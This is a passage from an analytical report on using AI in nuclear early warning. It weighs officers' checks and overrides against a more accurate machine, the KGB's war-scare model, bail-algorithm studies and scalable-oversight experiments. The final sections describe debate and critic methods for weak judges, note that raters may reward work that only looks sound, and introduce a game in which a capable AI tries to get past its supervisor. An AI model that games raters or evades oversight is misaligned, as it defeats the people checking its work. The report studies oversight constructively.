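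Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how long any of this would take, so the figures below are invented. In this example, missiles will land in twelve minutes. Officers take seven minutes to assess the warning without the machine, and the machine takes three. Checking the machine's assessment takes six.

| Procedure | Minutes used | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Officers assess the warning alone | 7 | 5 |
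| Machine assesses it, and nobody checks | 3 | 9 |
| Machine assesses it, then officers check | 9 | 3 |
| Machine assesses it while officers check | 6 | 6 |

The machine saves four minutes, but checking its assessment takes six, so an officer who waits for the assessment and then checks it has two minutes less to decide than without the machine. An officer who checks the assessment has more time to decide than without the machine only if the check takes less time than the machine saves.

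Officers could save time by starting their checks before the machine has finished, as in the last row of the table. From the first alarm, one team could look for sensor faults and call the radar sites while the machine runs. That leaves six minutes to decide, one more than the officers had on their own. However, this works only for checks that don't depend on the machine's answer, such as testing whether a satellite is working. Officers can't examine why the machine gave weight to a particular intercepted message until it has done so. Radar also can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, however early the checks start.

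The officers could also make their own full assessment while the machine makes its own. That would still take seven minutes and leave five, and the president would get a second opinion. But if the two assessments conflicted, somebody would have to choose between them.

A different objection is that people's assessments need checking too. If checking the officers' assessment also took six minutes, their procedure would last thirteen minutes and the missiles would already have landed. Using the machine would still save four minutes. Amoroso and colleagues' argument therefore works only if a machine's assessment needs more checking than a person's.

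Their point about average accuracy does not show this, because an officer's good record doesn't guarantee a correct judgment in a given case either. Their points about strange errors and opacity are better reasons. Officers know what sort of mistakes tired colleagues make, and they can ask a colleague to explain a judgment and understand the answer. They also do some of this checking as they go, so the seven minutes may already include it. Still, the evidence of strange errors that Amoroso and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI. People are good at recognising everyday objects but have no natural talent for reading satellite infrared data, so they may be less able to catch a machine's mistakes there.

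The argument shows that faster processing won't automatically give leaders more time, but not that AI will leave them with less. That depends on how long the extra checks take and how many can run in parallel. Accuracy also matters, so leaders may be better off with three minutes to consider a well-checked warning than with five to consider a poor one.

All of this assumes that a check exists and takes a known number of minutes. There may be no adequate way to check a claim about what a foreign leader intends, however much time officers have.

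### The KGB's computer model

In the 1970s, the Soviet KGB built and used a computer model to help estimate when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015, describes the model in detail. The Board, which advises the president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

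According to the Board, the KGB began using the model in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that without such a model it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries.

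The model reduced all this to a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70 to allow a margin. Below 40, they considered it dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score was 45.

Officials could check many of the inputs, such as the size of the workforce or the number of missiles, but they had no set of past nuclear attacks on which to test the weights. The experts also assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it became sufficiently superior. The score could therefore fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if nobody in Washington had considered a first strike. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that the model had a record of accurate warnings. It was far less capable than the superhuman system imagined here, but its users had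 similar trouble judging whether its warnings were right.

The reports reportedly went to the Politburo once a month. The Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much the score influenced them. It found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had prepared a response to a particular score. However, the declassified text contains an assertion that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The passage before this assertion is blacked out.

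The search for evidence of an American attack is better documented. According to Fischer, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to produce an estimate, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. In Fischer's view this was a long-range forecast, but the Politburo reacted as if the danger were immediate. That May the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would look for the signs together, in what became Operation RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

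The estimate may not have caused the alert. Fischer also points to American naval and air operations that began probing Soviet borders in February 1981 and exposed gaps in Soviet warning systems. Memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 also played a part.

### How doubtful reports reached Moscow

Operation RYAN was a poor test of the fears behind the model. Officers abroad looked for signs that the United States was preparing to attack, and finding none would have given Moscow some reason to relax. But headquarters told the officers what to look for and praised them when they found it.

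The list of signs was long, and some were odd. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 study that draws on East German and Czechoslovak archives, lists examples such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections. Blood drives were also on the list, because a country expecting war might stock up on blood.

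The KGB's London station duly reported a local campaign for blood donors. According to the Board, headquarters singled out this report as especially interesting in March 1984. The campaign was real, but the report was almost worthless as a sign of war, since blood drives also happen in peacetime. That month the station also sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

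None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was wrong. They kept reporting anyway. KGB field reports customarily gave no specific sources, so headquarters could easily have mistaken a newspaper story for a secret agent's discovery. If several stations had picked up the same story, it could have looked like several pieces of evidence. The Board describes a cycle in which fear in Moscow led to more reports, which then increased the fear.

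Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought watching for signs of attack was a waste of time. He set up a round-the-clock centre to do it anyway, because orders from above were not open to discussion. Soviet leaders might have found the doubts of experienced officers useful, but the officers' reports did little to convey them.

### What Soviet leaders believed

Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Much of the argument concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Board reports that during the exercise Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Some units kept aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Board concluded that the fear was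 genuine and that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", though it found the depth of Soviet concern about the exercise hard to gauge. Fischer also thinks that genuine fear is closer to the truth than propaganda.

Miles disputes much of this, arguing that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact officials did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project "have yet to be taken". Many officials also distrusted computer analysis. One in Moscow pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. Miles finds no evidence that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike, and traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, the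 KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky.

The two accounts may be partly about different things. The Board describes a score for the overall balance of power, which the KGB could have been calculating since 1979. Miles mostly discusses a system for recognising an imminent attack, which could still have been unfinished in 1983. The accounts would still partly conflict, because the Board considered the model a major influence on Soviet fears, while Miles does not believe RYAN was reliable enough to guide policy.

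Other historians are similarly divided. Nate Jones and Taylor Downing have written of a dangerous near miss, while Mark Kramer, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny are among the sceptics. Miles notes that historians who use Warsaw Pact archives tend to be less alarmed than those who rely on Western records. This favours the sceptics, but the KGB's archives remain largely closed, so some of the most relevant evidence is missing. In 1984, President Reagan asked whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive's answer, that both were true, may have been the best one.

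Historians have had about four decades to study this question, with access to defectors, memoirs and several countries' secret files. Officers in a crisis would have to judge a leader's intentions with far less evidence and time.

In 1984, American analysts told the president that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board objected that the evidence could not support such certainty. It wanted analysts to set out each major interpretation and estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. The Board thought that a reasonable analyst with the evidence available in 1984 might have considered propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle the most likely explanation, but should also have seen that dismissing the Soviet fear would be the most dangerous mistake if the fear was real.

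During Able Archer, American officers in Europe noticed that parts of the Soviet forces were on unusual alert. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces there, recommended against raising American readiness. The Board thought this had reduced the danger, but said the officers "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance".

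## When a less accurate officer should follow or refuse the machine

Perroots's instinct was right in 1983, but one success cannot show whether officers should trust such instincts over a machine that is usually more accurate than they are. Deciding what to believe also does not settle what to do, because an officer can reasonably believe that an attack is probably under way and still refuse to act on the warning.

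### Why overriding usually costs accuracy

Suppose half of all serious alerts are real attacks. Suppose also that the machine judges 99 percent of alerts correctly, the officer judges 90 percent correctly, and each answers only yes or no. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so the officer is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. With these invented figures, 10,000 alerts would turn out as follows.

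| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 8,910 | 990 |
| Machine wrong | 90 | 10 |

The officer and the machine disagree on 1,080 of 10,000 alerts, and the machine is right on 990 of those disagreements, or 91.7 percent (0.099/(0.099 + 0.009)). An officer who never defers to the machine gets 9,000 alerts right. One who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 9,450, and one who always defers gets 9,900.

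Overriding the machine would help if the officer could pick out the 90 disagreements in which it is wrong. Suppose an odd sensor reading accompanies all 90. Overriding whenever that reading appears would still lower accuracy if it also appeared in more than 90 of the 990 disagreements in which the machine is right, or one in eleven. Strong doubt about the machine would probably appear more often than that, because the officer is wrong in all 990 of those cases and people who are wrong often feel sure they are right.

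The officer's opinion is still useful, because the machine is wrong in about one in 900 alerts when the officer agrees with it and one in twelve when the officer disagrees. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look again if there is time, but the machine is still more likely to be right.

### When refusal is right although the machine is probably correct

Counting correct answers treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. To weigh them differently, let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, M the loss from not acting on a true warning, and p the probability that the attack is real. The expected loss is (1 − p)F from acting and pM from holding back. Acting is better only if pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

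If F is 20 times M, the threshold for acting is a 95.2 percent (20/21) probability of attack. If the machine reports an attack and the officer disagrees, the probability is 91.7 percent, so the officer should refuse to act even though the machine is probably right. Of every twelve such alerts, eleven are real and one is false. Refusing all twelve loses 11M from the missed attacks, while acting on all twelve loses 20M from the false alert.

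Suppose the machine's accuracy is 99.9 percent and everything else stays the same. When it reports an attack and the officer disagrees, the probability of attack is 0.0999/(0.0999 + 0.0009), or 99.1 percent. The same rule then favours acting, as it does whenever the machine's accuracy is above about 99.45 percent.

If an officer's veto rests only on the harm a false alarm would do, the case for it weakens as the machine becomes more accurate, even though the officer is as skilled as before and a false alarm would be as terrible. The case weakens just as much if commanders only believe the machine has improved, because they have to act on their estimate of its accuracy. If they believed the machine was 99.9 percent accurate when it was 99 percent accurate, they would act on all twelve of the alerts above and lose 20M instead of 11M. Showing 99.9 percent accuracy would take about 3,000 representative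 cases without an error.

A higher ratio of F to M delays the point at which the officer should give up the veto, but doesn't prevent it. If F is 1,000 times M, the threshold is 99.9 percent, and a machine that was right about 99.99 percent of the time would meet it even when the officer disagreed. Only someone who thinks that no advantage of launching promptly could justify any risk of an accidental nuclear war would always keep the veto, and that person has in effect chosen to ride out every attack.

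Each possible action has its own threshold. Waking the president does little harm if the alarm is false, so F might be a twentieth of M, which puts the threshold at 4.8 percent. If the officer reports an attack and the machine doesn't, the probability of attack in the example is still 8.3 percent, so the president should be woken. Dispersing bombers is a harder case, since the adversary may see it and become alarmed.

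### Rare attacks and shared mistakes

Assuming that half of all alerts are real attacks greatly overstates the risk in ordinary times. Working in odds shows how much this matters. If the machine is 99 percent accurate on both real attacks and harmless events, its report of an attack multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. A report of an attack from an officer who is 90 percent accurate multiplies the odds by 9, and a report of no attack divides them by 9. The table gives the probability of an attack once the machine has reported one.

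| Chance of attack before the alert | 99% machine, officer disagrees | 99% machine, officer agrees | 99.9% machine, officer disagrees | 99.9% machine, officer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91.7% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 55.0% | 99.0% | 92.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 47.1% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

When only one alert in 1,000 is real, an officer applying the 20-to-1 ratio should refuse in all four cases, even if the officer and the better machine agree. In a severe crisis, the starting probability that an alert is real is much higher, so the case for refusing is weakest then, which is also when people are most frightened.

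These calculations assume a machine that answers yes or no. The system imagined at the start of the report instead gives a probability of 94 percent. If it is well calibrated, that figure already reflects how rare attacks are, and an officer who lowers it for that reason counts the rarity twice. The officer can properly adjust the figure only for evidence the machine lacked. If the officer's "no" rests on separate evidence and is as reliable as in the calculations above, it lowers the probability to about 64 percent. If it rests on evidence the machine has already analyzed more accurately, the probability should stay at 94 percent.

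The officer's judgment helps even less if the officer and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If decoys that fool the machine usually fool the officer too, the officer might be wrong in 60 of the machine's 100 errors across the 10,000 alerts, instead of 10, while still making 1,000 errors in total. The machine would then be right in 95.9 percent of disagreements, just above the 95.2 percent threshold, so the officer's objection would no longer justify refusing. Agreement would also be less reassuring, because both would be wrong in about one in 150 of the alerts they agree on, instead of one in 900.

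Medicine provides some evidence that combining judgments helps when their errors differ. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, found that groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two make systematically different errors. Officers who train on the machine's past assessments, or who see its answer before forming their own, would probably come to share its errors. Having them record a judgment first would help keep their errors independent of the machine's.

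### Who should set the cost ratio

The ratio of F to M expresses how bad people consider each outcome, so testing cannot establish it. Courts face a milder form of this problem when they decide what probability of reoffending makes a defendant "high risk". In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

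For a nuclear launch, M is easy to overestimate. Launching does not stop warheads already on their way, so the cities under attack suffer either way. A country that waits mainly loses the missiles in its silos and the chance to destroy their targets. If it has plenty of submarines at sea, it may lose fairly little, while F includes the nuclear war that a mistaken launch would start. On that view, a ratio of 20 to 1 between F and M is much too low. Supporters of launch under attack would count weaker deterrence as part of M. But deterrence weakens when a country is known to wait, so this matters more for choosing a policy in peacetime than for deciding what to do once the enemy has launched.

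In the American system the ratio should belong to the president, who alone can order a strike, while officers and machines supply the probability. But software engineers could end up setting it without anyone noticing, because somebody has to choose a threshold before a system can turn probabilities into a recommendation or a label such as "attack".

Recommendations also affect decisions in their own right. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice could expect less blame if things went wrong. An officer who refused a machine's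 explicit recommendation to treat an alert as an attack would also worry about being blamed. This is a reason for a warning system to report a probability without a recommendation.

Leaders could set the ratio for each kind of action in advance, when they have time to argue and nobody is afraid. But they cannot foresee the circumstances, and an adversary who learned the threshold would know how much deception it needed. Even so, a ratio chosen in peacetime seems better than one that a few exhausted people work out in six minutes. Neither method gives a say to the people in other countries who would be killed in response to a false alarm.

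### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have long disagreed about what people should do with their own reasons once they recognise that somebody else is better at finding the truth. Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's belief should replace those reasons. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book on this view in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that the reason to adopt the authority's belief does not depend on what that belief is. An officer who accepts the machine as an authority therefore has as much reason to believe it when it reports an attack as when it reports none.

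The main support for this view is an argument from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, which Lackey (2018) calls the track record argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. If I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, but only give its opinion extra weight in forming my own, my error rate falls to the authority's where the extra weight changes my mind and stays at my own higher rate everywhere else, so I would do better to defer every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5 percent of the time if they pick those trials at random.

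Lackey accepts that following an authority can improve a person's record but denies that the person must set aside their own reasons. Someone could weigh those reasons, find that the authority's word always outweighs them, and be right just as often as someone who ignored them. Lackey also asks how anyone who set aside all other evidence could recognise an authority's claim as absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can be grounds for no longer treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that judging a claim outrageous means comparing it with everything else one knows, which is still weighing evidence.

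In the earlier example, the machine's report counts for 99 to 1 and the officer's for 9 to 1, so an officer who weighs them correctly will believe the machine in every ordinary disagreement, just as if its report had replaced the officer's reasons. The two views differ only when the officer learns something much stronger, such as that somebody has loaded a training tape into the live computer, as happened in November 1979. Lackey's account handles that case more naturally. On that account, the tape is very strong evidence, and the officer can let it outweigh the machine's report without first deciding whether the machine is still an authority.

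Lackey proposes better policies than constant deference, such as following an authority except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. The first policy would improve anyone's record, but people cannot reliably tell knowing from feeling sure. In practice they would override the machine whenever they felt sure, which helps only if their certainty identifies its errors well enough to pass the one-in-eleven test. Raz's argument still works as practical advice for people who find too many exceptions.

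Lackey holds that an expert adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague's one-line report. The specialist may well know that the diagnosis is true but cannot say what the scans showed, and Lackey thinks a specialist should not flatly assert a diagnosis on that basis. Similarly, if an officer passes the machine's 94 percent to the president and the president asks why, the officer can describe the machine's record but not the evidence in this case. The officer should at least make clear that the figure is the machine's, so that the president does not mistake it for the officer's own independent assessment.

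### Artificial authorities

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even highly accurate AI systems cannot have genuine expertise and that people have no duty to rely on their predictions. The first claim matters little to officers, since people rely on thermometers without considering them experts. Whether officers should rely on the machine depends more on whether its accuracy extends to the case in front of them.

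Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems could count as authorities but thinks that replacing one's own reasons is riskier with a machine than with a human expert. A machine gives few signs of hesitation, and its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange proposes deferring unless the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

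In nuclear warning, the most important requirement is that the machine has been validated on the kind of judgment it is making. Missile tests and space launches could validate its judgment that an object is a missile, so Lange's default would favour following it on that question. They could not validate its judgment that a leader has decided to attack, so officers should not defer to it there, however well it does at everything else. The officers' own guess may also be unreliable, and if neither can be trusted, it is sensible to be less confident and choose actions that can be undone.

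If refusing the machine requires a comparably reliable authority, an officer's own judgment would rarely qualify, since an officer who is right 90 percent of the time is much less reliable than a machine that is right 99 percent of the time. Evidence the machine lacks is the most promising ground for refusal, but also the hardest to establish. For example, a duty officer may have learned by telephone that a radar is under repair but have no way to find out whether the machine took this into account. A system that listed its inputs would make this much easier to check, even if it could not explain its reasoning.

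### Choosing between the officers and the machine

When the officers and the machine disagree, the president is a novice who has to choose between two experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could justify such a choice: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past records.

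A novice usually cannot assess an expert's technical claims, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice can notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. This warning applies especially to language models, which can write a fluent defence of almost any conclusion. The president would do better to look at records and appraisals, which people can examine long before a crisis. Interests also matter, because a company that sells the system has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy, and officers whose jobs it threatens have a reason to play it down.

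The number of people who agree with a claim can be misleading evidence for it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If a hundred of them agree with the guru, an outsider learns little more than from the guru's word alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this example is not true in general. A follower who would have objected to an obvious mistake does add some evidence by agreeing. Either way, the value of a second opinion depends on how likely its holder was to disagree if the first was wrong.

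Three officers who judge independently could outweigh the machine. If the prior odds are even and three such officers, each right 90 percent of the time, all disagree with the machine, their combined verdict carries odds of 729 to 1, against the machine's 99 to 1. The machine would then have only about a 12 percent chance of being right. With two such officers, it would have a 55 percent chance. But three officers in one room who look at the same faint signature and hear each other's comments may provide little more evidence than one. The same goes for three AI systems trained on the same data.

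### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

The best field evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings, where American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain.

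Judges may override the algorithm because they predict a different outcome or accept a different level of risk, just as an officer may doubt a warning or believe it and refuse to act. To compare only their predictions, the three economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved had the algorithm released the 80 percent it rated safest. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did, but preferred to release more of them, would do as well as the algorithm on this measure.

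Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The economists could therefore extrapolate from how misconduct by released defendants varied with judges' release rates.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use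 and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

The 10 percent show that people can improve on an algorithm by overriding it, but it is doubtful that warning officers could do the same. The bail algorithm was a simple points system that left out much of what the judges' reports contained, whereas a system that fused every available source would leave officers with much less information of their own. Commanders would also struggle to find out which officers to trust. Even with tens of thousands of cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges were good at overriding but generally could not identify which ones. A warning centre would have only a handful of serious alerts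 from which to judge its officers.

Electoral pressure did not improve outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

Results from other fields are mixed. Hiring managers who often overrode a screening test ended up with worse employees, according to research that the 2023 bail study cites. Yet doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow official guidelines on medication, possibly because they know more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is still limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

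### Whether people and machines do better together

In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare the person, the machine and the pair more directly by testing them on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this research in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, the person alone 55 percent and the pair 69 percent.

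People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. They usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, as the imagined warning system would be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, had shown no overall gain or loss, which gave some reason to hope that the problem was fading.

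Newer evidence does not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new since the first review. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but worse than the better partner working alone by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That shortfall was 0.23 in the 2024 review, but the two reviews cover different systems and tasks, so the change does not show that people are getting worse at working with AI.

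Only 171 of the new results could be used for the comparison with the better partner. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, with small human checks. The experiments vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one job. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes. If it holds for nuclear warning, officers would contribute more by testing sensors and calling radar sites than by judging the machine's conclusion.

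The way a machine gives advice seems to matter a great deal. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Working alone, people answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly, the weaker model 39 percent and the stronger model 71 percent. Conversation raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger, and people improved even on questions that the models could not answer alone.

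Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Those people gained almost entirely by following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working without it. This is troubling for human oversight of a warning system, because an officer's judgment is supposed to help when the machine is wrong. A system that sends a duty officer a probability and a short explanation resembles this one-way experiment much more than the conversations.

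Conversation might help officers, but the evidence comes from older language models whose accuracy was close to people's own. There is less to gain in the example of the 10,000 alerts, where an officer who could always tell whether they or the machine was right would raise accuracy from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. That would still remove nine-tenths of the machine's errors, so even part of that gain would be worthwhile if conversation could achieve it in the few minutes available. Commanders could not just pick their best analysts for the job, because the people who did best alone in the experiment did not always do best with AI.

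People might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI pairs has neglected learning, and that people cannot adapt how they work with an AI unless conditions help them learn. Warning officers would have to practise their overrides mainly in exercises, because they lack the steady supply of real cases that bail judges have.

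## Using AI critics and debate to help a weaker judge

The people in those experiments mostly had to spot an AI system's mistakes on their own. A second AI system could look for the mistakes and point them out. This idea comes from scalable oversight, the study of how a less capable judge can supervise a more capable AI system.

Researchers proposed scalable oversight because people cannot always judge the work that AI models are trained to do. Developers train language models partly by having people rate their answers and adjusting the models to produce answers that people rate highly. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire social science research project, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. If the raters cannot tell whether the project is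 sound, training may reward work that only looks sound.

A warning officer has the same difficulty but less room for error, because the officer needs the right verdict on a single alert, while training can tolerate some wrong ratings among thousands.

### Consultancy, debate and critics

Suppose an AI system writes a program that handles dates, and a judge who could not have written it has to decide whether it works. In consultancy, the judge hears only from one AI, which argues for its answer, and in some versions the judge can ask it questions. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier experiments in which researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

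In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If one AI claims that a program works for every date, the other needs to find only one date for which it fails, such as 29 February. The judge can then check the program's result for that date by hand.

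In proposer-critic debate, one AI, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. Another, the critic, decides whether to endorse or attack that answer and explains why. Neither has to defend an answer it knows is wrong, whereas ordinary debate always needs somebody to defend the wrong answer, even if both AIs know the right one.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, presumably because they could quote the relevant passages. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

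### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested proposer-critic debate on tasks where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. They could check every answer with software, so they knew which of the judge's verdicts were right.

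The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger AI with a weaker one. The stronger AI served as both proposer and critic, and the weaker AI served as judge. In one pairing, working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5 percent.

Their measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. The F1 score for correct answers is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of answers labelled "correct" that are correct, and R is the share of correct answers that receive that label. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect answers. If 75 percent of answers are correct and a judge approves every answer, the judge is right 75 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its score for incorrect answers is 0.

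The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the researchers replaced consultancy with proposer-critic debate.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
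| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing was only 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. In all three successful pairings, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. If the same happened in a warning centre, officers would accept fewer false alarms without missing more attacks.

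Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument from the successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. On the programming problems, the researchers also added a second consultant that defended its own answer, but this did not close the gap with debate. The judges seem to have benefited from criticism, not just from hearing more argument.

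A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in both failed pairings it was no better. With a stronger judge, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge could already catch many of the mistakes.

The judge also had to verify the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. If the critic says that a program fails on 29 February, for example, the judge has to work through that date instead of only noting that the critic disagrees. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings did their own checking at least 78 percent of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Officers might likewise check less if they felt that a second system had done the checking for them.

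Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The successful judges also ended up about as accurate as their critics, so they would have done roughly as well by simply accepting the critic's verdict. But nobody could safely do that without first knowing that the critic was better than the judge, and finding that out takes many cases with known answers.

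### Oversight as a game between unequal players

A superhuman warning system might be much further ahead of its officers than these proposers were of their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as this gap grows. They modelled oversight as a game between a supervisor, called the Guard, and a usually more capable opponent, called Houdini, that tries to get past it.

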